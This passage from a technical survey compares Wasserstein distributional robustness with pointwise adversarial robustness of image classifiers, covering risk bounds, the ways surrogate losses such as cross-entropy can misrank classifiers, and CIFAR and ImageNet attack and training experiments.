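A larger radius raises the adversarial risk but lowers (ρ/ε)^p, so one can compute the bound at several radii and keep the lowest. For the earlier classifier, whose inputs lie at distances from the decision boundary spread evenly between 0 and 1, the adversarial error rate at radius ε is ε. With a W_2 budget of 0.01, the bound is ε + 0.0001/ε², which reaches its minimum of 8.8% at ε ≈ 0.058. The true worst-case error rate is 6.7%. With p = 1 and the same budget, the best bound is 20% and the true value is 14.1%.

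The bound is loose because it counts some of the damage twice. It assumes that the adversary reaches every input within ε for free and then spends the whole budget on the rest. A formula that Ho-Nguyen and Wright use for p = 1 corrects this. In its version for general p, an input at distance d < ε from an error contributes 1 − (d/ε)^p instead of 1:

D_ρ(f) = smallest value, over ε > 0, of (ρ/ε)^p + average of max(0, 1 − (d/ε)^p)

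For the evenly spread inputs and p = 2, the average is 2ε/3. The sum is lowest at ε ≈ 0.067, where it equals the exact answer, 6.7%.

For classification error with fixed labels, then, the adversarial error rates at all radii together determine the distributional risk. They give the share of inputs within each distance of an error, and the adversary's best allocation depends on nothing else. Ho-Nguyen and Wright express the same fact through the conditional value-at-risk, a term from finance for the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. The W_1 error rate is at most r exactly when

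r × (average distance to an error among the share r of inputs closest to one) ≥ ρ

We can check this again with the evenly spread inputs. The closest fraction r of them has an average distance of r/2, and r × r/2 equals 0.01 when r ≈ 14.1%.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* points out that the allocation is easy once the distances are known, but that computing them exactly for a nonlinear classifier can be hard. Distances found by attacks may be too long, which makes the estimate of distributional risk too low. Certified radii may be too short but never too long, so using them in the allocation gives a valid upper bound on that risk for the data set. This bound uses much more of the information in the certificates than a count of how many exceed one chosen ε.

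### The same bound for training data and reachable sets

The bound uses the adversarial risk over the whole population, but a developer has only a sample. Campi and colleagues estimate this risk from the training data alone. They count the training points whose balls contain a failure, plus those that touch the edge of what the predictor accepts. From this count they derive an upper limit on adversarial risk that holds with a chosen confidence. Adding ρ/ε gives a limit on the error rate after a W_1 shift, such as the move from a simulator to the real world.

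In one of their examples, a predictor gives a band of values for each input and fails if the true value lies outside it. They trained it on 500 points and considered perturbations of up to 0.05. Ordinary training gave a count of 24 and an adversarial risk between 1.6% and 11%. Training on a few perturbed copies of each point lowered the count to 7 and the upper limit on the risk to 5.5%, but made the band 13% wider. Both risk ranges hold with 99.99% confidence.

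A developer can compare many radii with little loss of confidence. If the limit for one radius fails with probability β, the chance that any of h limits fails is at most h × β, so with β at one in a million, comparing 100 radii still leaves 99.99% confidence. The method for estimating adversarial risk requires training by convex optimisation, which excludes neural networks, but adding ρ/ε does not have this restriction.

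Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply this theorem to systems that evolve by unknown rules. They use recorded trajectories to estimate a reachable set for each time step, which is a region that should contain the system at that step. A new trajectory fails if it leaves the region for any step. They prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability for every distribution within a W_1 distance ρ is at most the estimated limit on adversarial failures plus ρ/ε, where ε is the size of the perturbations to whole trajectories.

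Since p = 1, the second term shrinks slowly as the radius ε grows. In Pantazis and Chong's simulation, the shift had a W_1 distance of at most 0.0243. Keeping the second term at 5% would require a radius of 0.49, about twenty times that distance, and the regions would have to fail rarely under perturbations that large. Pantazis and Chong acknowledge that the term can become large for very different distributions unless ε changes too.

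The experiment used 1,000 trajectories for training and 3,000 for testing. The test trajectories came from a shifted distribution, whose starting points and disturbances had slightly different averages and about 5% more spread. The measured failure rate stayed below the theoretical limit for all three shapes of region tested. This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence that the limit is close to the true worst-case failure rate, because the limit covers the worst distribution in the ball and the experiment tested only one mild shift.

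### Limiting the slope everywhere

The term (ρ/ε)^p is necessary because adversarial risk at ε doesn't restrict the loss at distances beyond ε. A global Lipschitz condition, which limits the slope of the loss to s everywhere, removes the need for this term. By the earlier slope bound, the excess distributional risk is then at most sρ for every order p, because the average distance moved is at most ρ. This bound can still be informative when ρ = ε.

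The condition applies to the loss as a function of the input, and a predictor with a small slope can still violate it. The predictor f(x) = 0.001x has slope 0.001 everywhere, yet its squared error gets steeper without limit as the error grows. With absolute error, the excess risk is at most 0.001ρ at every order. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) restricts its W_1 method to losses with a bounded slope, because a loss that grows faster than linearly can have infinite W_1 risk. For the linear predictors in the paper, the W_1 problem then reduces to minimising the ordinary risk plus a penalty on the size of the weights.

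A count of errors jumps from 0 to 1, so it never satisfies the condition directly. One can replace it with a ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the score for the right answer rises to 1. The ramp loss is never below the count of errors, and for a linear classifier its slope is at most the dual norm of the weights, so the W_1 error rate is at most the average ramp loss plus ρ times that norm. Scaling the weights and offset by the same positive number changes the ramp loss but not the answers, so one can choose the scale that gives the lowest bound. The duality formula in Ho-Nguyen and Wright implies that this lowest bound equals the exact distributional risk.

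Chu's upper bound replaces the straight line with a concave curve, and Zhang and colleagues use a similar condition. If moving a data point by a distance t never raises its loss by more than φ(t^p), where φ is continuous and concave with φ(0) = 0, the excess risk is at most φ(ρ^p). Two earlier bounds are special cases:

- With p = 1, the line φ(u) = s × u gives the global Lipschitz bound sρ.
- If a classifier makes no errors within ε of the data, the line φ(u) = u/ε^p gives (ρ/ε)^p.

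Neither bound is always tighter. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, has a slope of at most 5, and is zero within 0.1 of every data point, then a W_2 shift of 0.01 raises the expected loss by at most 0.05 under the slope bound and at most 0.01 under the bound based on the 0.1 radius. For a shift of 0.08, the limits are 0.40 and 0.64.

Low local sensitivity can supply a global limit if it holds at every possible input and not only at the data. Suppose the output never changes by more than S when an input moves by ε, wherever the input starts. An input that travels a distance t in a straight line can do so in at most t/ε + 1 steps of length ε or less, so its output changes by at most S × (t/ε + 1). If the loss rises by at most one unit per unit of change in the output, as absolute error does, averaging over the coupling gives

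excess distributional risk ≤ S × (ρ/ε + 1)

With S = 0.01 and ρ = ε, the excess is at most 0.02. The classifier whose inputs all lie 2ε from an error does not meet this requirement. Its scores are constant near the data but must change somewhere before the nearest error. Certificates for test images cannot rule out such changes farther away. A network with a known limit on its steepness provides the global guarantee, but the limit may be too high for the guarantee to be of much use.

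## Does stable risk guarantee a stable predictor?

Stable risk does not guarantee a stable predictor either. Suppose every input has the label 0, and a predictor outputs −1 for inputs below zero and +1 for all others. Its squared error is 1 everywhere, so its risk is 1 under every distribution that keeps the labels at 0. Its excess distributional risk is therefore zero for every budget ρ and every order p, yet moving an input from just below zero to zero changes the output by 2.

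In this example, the loss hides the predictor's instability. Averaging over inputs can also hide it, and a fragile classifier can even have a lower surrogate loss than a robust one.

### When the loss ignores a change in output

Squared error does not distinguish between guessing 1 too high and guessing 1 too low. A count of errors distinguishes even less, because it records only whether each prediction is wrong. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", and a faint change to the photograph makes it answer "ship", the count stays the same because both answers are wrong. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) counts wrong predictions rather than changed ones because its subject is risk.

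The adversarial error rate still limits how many answers can change. If a nudge changes the answer, the old and new answers cannot both match the label, so the input counts as an adversarial error. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of inputs wrong, and nudges raise this to 12%. Nudges can then change the answer on at most 12% of inputs. The limit is not the increase of two percentage points, because the inputs that were wrong from the start may all be unstable too.

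The limit disappears if the label changes with the input, as in the exact-in-the-ball definition of adversarial risk. For example, a rule might label a string "yes" if 20 particular bits are all 1, and "no" otherwise. A predictor that follows this rule exactly is never wrong, so its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero at every radius. But in a random string about ten of those bits are 0, and flipping them changes the prediction from "no" to "yes". This instability is not a fault, because the correct label changes too. Diochnos and colleagues found that, for rules of this kind, the average number of flips needed to change a prediction is about half the number of bits the predictor checks.

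### When the average hides rare inputs

Suppose only 1% of inputs are within ε of a jump in the output, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. An adversary who can move each input by at most ε can raise the loss only on that 1%, so the adversarial risk is at most 0.01 above the ordinary risk. Among 50,000 patients, invisible changes could still reverse the diagnoses of 500 people.

A shared budget does not identify these inputs either. Suppose the loss counts errors and the other 99% of inputs lie 10ε from the jump. With a W_2 budget of ε, the adversary can move the fragile 1% across the jump using almost none of the budget, and then move another 1% across, since 0.01 × (10ε)² = ε². The excess distributional risk is about 0.02. It would also be about 0.02 if every input lay about 7.1ε from the jump, too far for a shift of ε to carry any of them across.

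In an extreme example from Peng and Yang, a method learns a function on the interval from 0 to 1 from n samples, but its predictions stay badly wrong at about e^n equally spaced points (about 22,000 for ten samples). Together these points have probability zero, so the method's mean squared error can still shrink as fast as that of the best possible method. But a perturbation of at most e^(−n) can move any input to a bad point, so the adversarial risk never approaches zero. The problem shows up in the adversarial risk only because every input is close to a bad point. If there were only one bad point and inputs were spread evenly, perturbations of up to ε = 0.005 could reach it from only 1% of inputs.

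An average can also hide poor accuracy on a whole class. According to *GF-Score* (2026), Benz and colleagues first showed in 2021 that accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes. A classifier with ten equally common classes could average 60% while scoring 63% on nine of them and 33% on the tenth. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that the class accuracies formed two clusters under all of them. The gap between the clusters was especially wide for standard adversarial training and TRADES.

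### When a surrogate loss ranks classifiers wrongly

Developers often compare classifiers by worst-case cross-entropy when they care about the worst-case number of errors. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* contains two theorems about how far the rankings by these two measures can disagree. Both hold for every Wasserstein order p from 1 to ∞, with labels fixed and a tie between the correct class and another class counted as an error.

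According to the first theorem, a loss ranks classifiers in the same order as the error count, for every data set, every positive budget and every pair of classifiers, if and only if it has the form

L(f(x), y) = b_y + a × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right), with a > 0

Here b_y is an offset that depends only on the label. Losses of this form preserve the ranking because a shift cannot change the labels, so the offsets add the same amount to every classifier's risk.

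Examples without any shift show that no other loss works. Suppose two correct outputs for the same label have losses of 0.1 and 0.6, and a wrong output has a loss of 1. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of inputs and has a loss of 0.1 on the rest averages 0.19, which is lower than the average of a classifier that is always right with a loss of 0.6. All correct outputs for a label must therefore have the same loss. All wrong outputs for a label must also share one loss. If some have a loss of 1 and others 3, and correct outputs have none, a classifier with 60% mild errors averages 0.6, while one with only 40% severe errors averages 1.2. A similar comparison between labels shows that a must be the same for all of them. To extend the argument to positive budgets, the proof places the data points far apart and keeps each classifier's scores constant around each point, so that the adversary can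 move very little mass to where the scores differ.

The theorem shows that any loss of another form misranks some pair of classifiers on some data set, not that cross-entropy misranks most pairs.

The second theorem shows how severe the disagreement can be. It applies if, for some input and label, the lowest loss for a wrong output is higher than the lowest loss for a correct output, but no higher than the upper limit of the loss for correct outputs. Cross-entropy meets this condition, as do the hinge, logistic and exponential losses for two classes. For any such loss and any positive budget, there is a data set on which a classifier with a worst-case error rate as close to 100% as one likes scores better under the loss than a classifier with a worst-case error rate of zero.

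Two classes are enough for an example with p = ∞. Let 95% of the inputs be at 0 and the other 5% at 3ε, all with the same label.

- Classifier A gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the point ε, where it gives both classes ½.
- Classifier B gives the correct class a probability of 0.501 everywhere.

The adversary can move the inputs at 0 to the tie, where the cross-entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The inputs at 3ε are 2ε away from the tie, too far for the adversary to move them there. Classifier A's worst-case cross-entropy is therefore 0.95 × 0.693 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.66. Classifier B's is −ln 0.501 ≈ 0.69 wherever the adversary moves the inputs.

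| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the original inputs | 0% | 0% |
| Errors under the worst shift | 95% | 0% |
| Cross-entropy under the worst shift | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The exact tie isn't essential. If A gave the correct class a probability of 0.499 at that point, its worst-case cross-entropy would still round to 0.66.

At p = ∞, distributional risk equals adversarial risk, so comparing classifiers by their cross-entropy under attacks on single images can give the same wrong ranking. The problem comes from the loss, not the kind of shift. For p = 2, a similar example has all the data at 0 and the tie at 1.026ε. A budget of ε then moves 95% of the mass to the tie, because 0.95 × 1.026² ≈ 1, and the risks are again 0.66 and 0.69.

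With more than two classes, a classifier that is always wrong can have a lower cross-entropy than one that is always right. Among ten classes, a classifier can be right every time while giving the correct class a probability just above 1/10, which makes its cross-entropy about 2.3. A classifier that always splits its probability evenly between the correct class and one other class has a cross-entropy of only 0.69, but every prediction is a tie, which counts as an error.

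Such extreme misrankings are impossible when cross-entropy is low. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so the worst-case error rate is at most the worst-case cross-entropy divided by ln 2. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) uses this step for adversarial risk, and it also works for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. Classifier A reaches this bound, since 0.66/0.69 is about 95%. If a robust classifier has a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.05, any classifier with a lower one has a worst-case error rate below 7.2%. The two theorems are therefore most worrying for classifiers that still have a high loss under attack.

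### Whether better training removes the problem

Training the surrogate loss close to its minimum does not always remove the disagreement. A loss is consistent if classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches the lowest possible value also approach the lowest possible error rate. Many convex losses, including cross-entropy, are consistent for ordinary risk, but no convex loss is consistent for adversarial risk on every data distribution.

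Frank's paper describes a counterexample in which two equally common classes are both spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so each label is a coin toss. A classifier gives every point a score of 1/n, except the centre, which gets −1/n. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The adversary can move any input to the centre or to a point away from it, so it can always produce the wrong answer, and the adversarial error rate is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error rate of 50%. But as n grows, the scores approach zero and the worst-case cross-entropy approaches ln 2, the lowest possible value for coin-toss labels.

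This happens because, when the two labels are equally likely, a convex loss is never higher on average for a score of zero than for a decisive score. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if some decisive score has a strictly lower average loss than a score of zero when the labels are equally likely. The ramp loss meets this condition because a score of zero has a loss of 1 under either label, while a high score has a loss of 0 under one label and 1 under the other, for an average of ½.

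The choice of loss can noticeably affect a predictor's stability in simple cases. In one example in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), 1.2% of inputs were vulnerable to small changes under the best linear classifier for a ramp loss, compared with 10.4% for a hinge loss, though the hinge classifier made fewer ordinary errors. However, *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, 2021) finds that no continuous surrogate, including the ramp loss, is consistent without assumptions about the data when predictors are restricted to sets such as linear models or one-layer networks. By contrast, Frank and Niles-Weed's result allows any measurable classifier.

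The coin-toss example is unusual. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent for ordinary risk stays consistent under attack exactly when the classifiers with the lowest adversarial error rate differ only in regions where both answers are equally good.

Even a consistent loss can misrank classifiers that have not reached the minimum. The ramp loss meets the condition of the second theorem on misranking. In the two-group example, classifier A's worst-case ramp risk is about 0.95 if its confident scores are high enough to have no loss, and classifier B's is close to 1 if its margin is small enough.

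### What a small excess guarantees

A small excess distributional risk does limit how many inputs can suffer a large increase in loss. For each input, let I_ρ be the largest increase in its loss within distance ρ:

I_ρ(x, y) = sup L(f(x′), y) − L(f(x), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ

The average of I_ρ is the adversarial risk at radius ρ minus the ordinary risk. Since adversarial risk never exceeds distributional risk at the same radius, for every order p

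average of I_ρ ≤ D_ρ(f) − R(f)

I_ρ is never negative, because an input can stay where it is. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs whose loss can rise by t or more is therefore at most the excess divided by t. If the excess is 0.02, the loss can rise by 0.5 or more on at most 0.02/0.5 = 4% of inputs. This bound is the best possible without further information, because the excess is 0.02 when the loss can rise by exactly 0.5 on 4% of inputs and not at all on the rest.

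For finite p, the same excess gives a guarantee over larger distances. With a W_2 budget of ρ, at most 4% of inputs can have their loss rise by 0.5 within a distance r, for any r less than 5ρ. This is because the adversary can move a share (ρ/r)² of the mass by r, which is more than 4% when r is less than 5ρ. If more than 4% of inputs were this sensitive, the adversary could raise the risk by more than 0.02, which would contradict the assumed excess.

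| Order p | Distance within which at most 4% of inputs can have their loss rise by 0.5 |
|---|---|
| ∞ | Up to ρ |
| 2 | Less than 5ρ |
| 1 | Less than 25ρ |

In general, the distance can be anything below ρ × (t/excess)^(1/p). A small excess at a low order is therefore a stronger result than the same excess at p = ∞, but harder to achieve.

This approach protects every input only if the excess is tiny. On a test set of 10,000 equally weighted images, an excess below 0.00005 rules out an increase of 0.5 on any image. The calculation also requires an upper bound on the excess, but an attack provides only a lower bound.

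These guarantees concern the loss. To bound changes in the output, one can use the adversarial risk itself instead of the excess. With squared error, if the worst loss near an input x is w, the outputs at x and any nearby x′ both lie within √w of the label, so they differ by at most 2√w. The average squared change in the output is therefore at most four times the adversarial risk. Peng and Yang prove this for errors measured against the true, noise-free function, and the same argument works for labels. The factor of four is sometimes necessary. For the predictor that jumps from −1 to +1, inputs beside the jump have a squared change of 4 and a risk of 1.

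If the distributional risk is 0.01, the adversarial risk is at most 0.01, so the average squared change in output is at most 0.04. The output can therefore change by 0.5 or more on at most 0.04/0.25 = 16% of inputs. These bounds are less useful when labels are noisy, because noise raises the risk of even a perfectly stable predictor.

### Changing the measure

Replacing the loss with the distance between the outputs at x′ and x makes it possible to detect every change in the output. The coupling formulation of Bui and colleagues allows this because it keeps a copy of the original input. The predictor that jumps from −1 to +1 then no longer appears stable. Markov's inequality now applies to the change in output, so if the worst average change is 0.02, the output can change by 0.5 or more within ρ for at most 4% of inputs.

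Even this measure can miss rare inputs, because it is still an average. Reporting a separate result for each class or patient group helps if the fragile inputs belong to a known group. *GF-Score* does this by class for classifiers that are already trained, without running attacks. Training can also focus on the weakest classes. The method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* had slightly lower average accuracy under attack than TRADES but did substantially better on the worst classes.

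When fragile inputs are scattered across groups, accounting for them requires the worst-case error, meaning the maximum over all inputs. For regression with a smooth true function, Peng and Yang show that, as data accumulate, the best achievable worst-case error shrinks almost as fast as the best achievable average error. For functions of one variable with a limited slope and very small nudges, the worst-case error is larger by a factor of about (log n)^(1/3), where n is the number of samples. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 2.2 for 50,000 samples. However, the result assumes that the probability density is above a fixed positive level everywhere in the input space. This rules out very rare regions, so the result has little bearing on a type of scan that a hospital sees once a year.

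Ranking classifiers by their errors requires counting the errors directly, as the first theorem on misranking shows. Smooth losses can still help find the most damaging inputs.

One alternative is to compare classifiers after rescaling their scores, since multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes the cross-entropy but not the answers. This would correct the ranking in the example with two groups, because classifier B's cross-entropy could then fall almost to zero. But rescaling can fail even without a shift. Suppose one binary classifier is right on 90% of inputs with a margin of 1 and wrong on 10% with a margin of −100, while another is right on 80% with a margin of 1 and wrong on 20% with a margin of −1. Their lowest cross-entropies after rescaling are about 0.69 and 0.50, so the second classifier ranks higher despite making twice as many errors.

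No single loss can both preserve the ranking by errors and detect every change in output. A loss that preserves the ranking must assign the same value to all correct outputs for a given label, so it misses any change in confidence that leaves the answer correct. A developer who cares about both needs to report a worst-case error rate and a separate measure of how much the output changes.

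## How far the two measures differ on trained networks

At equal radius, accuracy under a shared budget cannot exceed accuracy under a cap on each move. Experiments can measure the gap and test whether the two accuracies rank networks in the same order.

A pointwise attack applies a separate limit to how far each image can move. Pointwise accuracy is therefore adversarial accuracy at p = ∞, and W_2 accuracy is adversarial accuracy when all images share a W_2 budget. The figures below come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true accuracies, and the gap between two figures may be larger or smaller than the true gap.

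### The first measurements

According to Bai and colleagues, researchers before 2023 had trained networks to withstand distribution shifts but tested them only with pointwise attacks. Their own W_2 attack divides one perturbation budget among all the images. It has three versions, which differ only in the loss they try to increase. The team ran the attack on about 60 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist small l∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images, and on about 20 trained to resist l2 changes. For the pointwise results, they used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

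| Attack | Average accuracy, l∞ radius 8/255 | Average accuracy, l2 radius 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W_2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W_2, score-ratio loss | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W_2, rectified score-ratio loss | 45.46% | 61.69% |

In l∞, the W_2 attack with cross-entropy left the networks more accurate than the pointwise attack did, so it must have missed many errors.

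It missed them because it wasted budget on images that the networks already got wrong. A pointwise attacker loses nothing by altering such an image, since that image's allowance cannot go to another. With a shared budget, altering it leaves less for other images and adds no errors. Cross-entropy makes this waste severe. At p = 2, the attack moves each image in proportion to the slope of its loss, and with two classes that slope is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. If the scores are equally steep everywhere, a misclassified image with a probability of 0.1 for its correct class moves nine times as far as a correctly classified one with a probability of 0.9. Because the budget counts squared distance, the misclassified image uses 81 times as much of it.

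The score-ratio loss compares the correct class's lead over its closest rival with the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. It keeps rising after an answer becomes wrong. Bai and colleagues' rectified version sets the loss to zero for every wrong answer, so the loss has no slope there and the image stays where it is. Only this version produced the gap that theory predicts, which was about 12 points in l∞ and 14 in l2.

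They also estimated the loss of accuracy without running an attack. Let C be the average loss on images that the network gets right, and W the average on those it gets wrong. When a share of the images turns from right to wrong, the average loss rises by about that share times W − C. A small W_2 budget ρ raises the average loss by about ρ times the root mean square of the slopes, so accuracy falls by at most about

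ρ × (root mean square slope) / (W − C)

The estimate assumes that a small shift hardly changes the average loss within either group. For one of the strongest networks at ρ = 1/255, it allows accuracy to fall to 86% of its original value, while the attack reduced it only to 97%. The estimate takes seconds to compute, while an attack takes minutes or hours, but it is unreliable at larger radii. At 8/255, its pointwise version predicted higher accuracy for some networks than they had under AutoAttack, because their loss no longer rose linearly.

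### A better use of the budget

The 2023 attack moves all of an image's mass to the single altered copy that the search returns. Suppose it moves one image by 0.06, past a boundary at 0.04, and another by 0.05 without reaching any boundary. The squared distances total 0.0061. Stopping the first image at the boundary and leaving the second alone would cause the same error with a total of 0.0016, and the attacker could use the remaining 0.0045 to move other images.

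*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* describes an attack that avoids this waste by searching for errors separately from allocating the budget. For each correctly classified image, the search picks the highest-scoring rival classes (three on CIFAR-10) and steps towards each until the answer changes, up to four times the radius away. It then repeatedly halves the last step to locate the boundary more precisely, and keeps the closest error. A linear program determines how much mass to move from each image. For error counts, this uses the budget on the nearest errors first.

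The researchers tested ten networks on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and four on ImageNet (a collection of larger photographs). They used an l∞ radius of 8/255 for the two CIFAR data sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows one ResNet-18, a fairly small network, for each data set. Each figure is the lowest accuracy any of their attacks produced.

| Data set | No attack | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
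|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

In 2023, Bai and colleagues measured a W_2 accuracy of 46.58% on the same CIFAR-10 network, 9 points below its pointwise accuracy. The gap is now 30 points, mostly because the perturbation budget is better distributed across images. Rerunning the 2023 attack gave an accuracy of 46.71%. Using the linear program to select among images from that attack, including some from a run at four times the radius and some moved back to the boundary, lowered accuracy to 31.42%, and the new search lowered it to 25.19%. At p = ∞, where one image can't use budget left over from another, optimising the mass changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

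The new search's success may be exaggerated because its published steps do not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so some of the altered images may not be valid. AutoAttack keeps them in that range, and with its images the linear program still reached 34.96%, about 12 points below the rerun of the 2023 attack.

The large gap does not require large moves. On CIFAR-10, the W_2 attack changed the prediction from right to wrong on 59.4% of all images. If it used its whole budget, the root mean square move of those images was 1/√0.594 ≈ 1.3 times the radius, or about 10 brightness steps instead of 8. At p = 1, the average move was about 11 steps. These averages suggest that most of the new errors came from changes only slightly larger than the pointwise cap, rather than from turning a few buses into lorries, which is the usual worry about finite p. Many images that survive a test at 8/255 are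 evidently close to failing it.

### Whether the rankings agree

Across 60 of the networks that Bai and colleagues tested in l∞, the correlation between pointwise and W_2 accuracy is about 0.83, so a network that does badly on one measure will usually do badly on the other. But among the ten networks with the highest pointwise accuracy, the correlation is only about 0.13. Correlations tend to shrink when the range of scores is narrow, but a developer who wants a robust network is choosing among networks in that range.

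Two RobustBench networks from 2021, one by Rebuffi and one by Gowal, had similar pointwise accuracies of 66.58% and 66.11%, but their W_2 accuracies were 47.97% and 59.34%. The Gowal network also had a higher W_2 accuracy than the pointwise leader, a 2023 network by Wang with a pointwise accuracy of 70.69% and a W_2 accuracy of 55.17%. At radii of 2/255 and 4/255, however, the Wang network had the higher W_2 accuracy. Under the l2 norm, the largest Wang network led on both measures.

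The order can also depend on the attack. The next table gives the results in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* for the six CIFAR-10 networks with the highest W_2 accuracy.

| Network | Pointwise accuracy | W_2 accuracy, 2023 attack | W_2 accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, larger | 73.82% | 58.72% | 42.57% |
| Bartoldson, smaller | 71.72% | 56.80% | 39.47% |
| Wang, larger | 70.84% | 55.57% | 38.32% |
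| Cui | 67.84% | 50.96% | 35.17% |
| Wang, smaller | 67.46% | 52.34% | 34.73% |
| Xu | 65.84% | 52.38% | 40.76% |

The Xu network ranks last on pointwise accuracy, fourth under the 2023 attack and second under the new one. The other five keep their pointwise order under the new attack. A network can rise like this if more of its images are within 8/255 of an error than in other networks, but the rest are farther from one. The ten CIFAR-10 networks rank in the same order at p = 1 and p = 2.

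These results make the 2023 comparisons less certain, because a stronger attack might reorder those networks too. But the Xu network's rise under the stronger attack suggests that weak attacks don't fully explain the disagreement between the two measures.

Ranking networks by a surrogate loss is another source of disagreement, as the theorems on misranking predict. The researchers compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other trained networks. One of the eight had higher worst-case accuracy and cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at p = 1, 2 and ∞, so it ranked above the ResNet-18 by accuracy but below it by cross-entropy.

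### Extra training against distribution shifts

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, took five RobustBench networks that already resisted pointwise attacks and trained them a little further against a W_2 adversary. They adapted TRADES by letting its adversary divide one budget among the images, and weighted the penalty for changes in the output six times as heavily as the ordinary loss.

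The budget covers the whole training set, but the network trains on batches of 512 images. The method therefore sets each batch's budget in proportion to the steepness of its loss, relative to an estimate from a random tenth of the training images. If the loss on a batch is 1.2 times as steep as the estimate, the batch gets a radius of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255. The adversary uses the rectified loss, but the network trains on cross-entropy because the rectified loss is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient for correcting them.

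The extra training took at most 20 passes through 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 images, whereas the Wang network's original training took 2,400 passes and used 20 million synthetic images.

| Network | Extra data in original training | Ordinary accuracy | Pointwise accuracy | W_2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang (TRADES) | None | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee | None | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
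| Gowal (2020) | Real images | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| Wang | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

All five networks gained W_2 accuracy. The two that had been trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images also gained pointwise accuracy, while the other three lost 1.4 to 3.1 points of it. Bai and colleagues attribute these losses to the smaller data set used in the extra training. They suggest training from scratch with penalties for both kinds of attack, but leave this to future work because of the computing it would need.

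Before the extra training, both measures ranked the five networks in the same order. Afterwards, Wang was ahead of Cui on pointwise accuracy but behind it on W_2 accuracy, and the same was true of Gowal and Chen and Lee. Training against one threat can therefore make the two measures rank networks differently.

The gains are less certain than the table suggests. It shows only the best of several training settings for each network, and for the Gowal network only one of eight settings raised W_2 accuracy. The study also didn't compare these networks with ones given the same amount of extra pointwise training, so some of the improvement in the first two networks might come from longer training alone. Finally, the study used the same type of attack for testing as for training. A gain of four or five points against that attack may not carry over to the new attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification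 Error*, which cut the W_2 accuracy of the original Cui and Wang networks to about 35%.

### Which training works best against pointwise attacks

Distributional risk is an upper bound on adversarial risk at the same radius, so distributional training might protect against pointwise attacks as well as pointwise training does. Staib and Jegelka tested this in 2017 on handwritten digits. They trained networks in six ways and attacked each with a 15-step pointwise search at l∞ radii of up to 0.2. Most of the training adversaries used a radius of 0.1.

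Ordinary training did worst, as expected. Multi-step pointwise training did best, ahead of the paper's multi-step W_2 training, which did better than the method of Sinha and colleagues. Even pointwise training with a single step per image was competitive with multi-step W_2 training. The ranking was much the same under l2 attacks, although only the method of Sinha and colleagues was trained for that norm.

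This does not contradict the upper bound. The bound allows a network to have error rates of 40% under both attacks, or 60% under W_2 attack and 10% under pointwise attack. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their W_2 training may have stopped short of the best solution, or that it traded some robustness to pointwise attacks for robustness to the stronger adversary. They did not test the networks with a W_2 attack, so the experiment cannot show whether the networks gained any protection against distribution shifts in return.

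They also varied p from 2 to 7 during training. As p rose, the distances the adversary chose for individual images clustered around 0.1, and the networks' accuracy approached that of single-step pointwise training. Both results are what one would expect from the equality at p = ∞.

### Overfitting

Pointwise training is known to cause robust overfitting, in which further training makes a network less accurate on attacked test images. This usually begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Training against a ball of distributions might prevent it, since the ball is meant to allow for the difference between the sample and the population.

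Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that it does not. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, running each method three times, and used Bui and colleagues' framework for the distributional training. The table shows accuracy under a ten-step pointwise attack at 8/255.

| Training | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end | Ordinary accuracy |
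|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 52.91% | 45.16% | 84.80% |
| Distributional | 53.23% | 46.60% | 83.87% |
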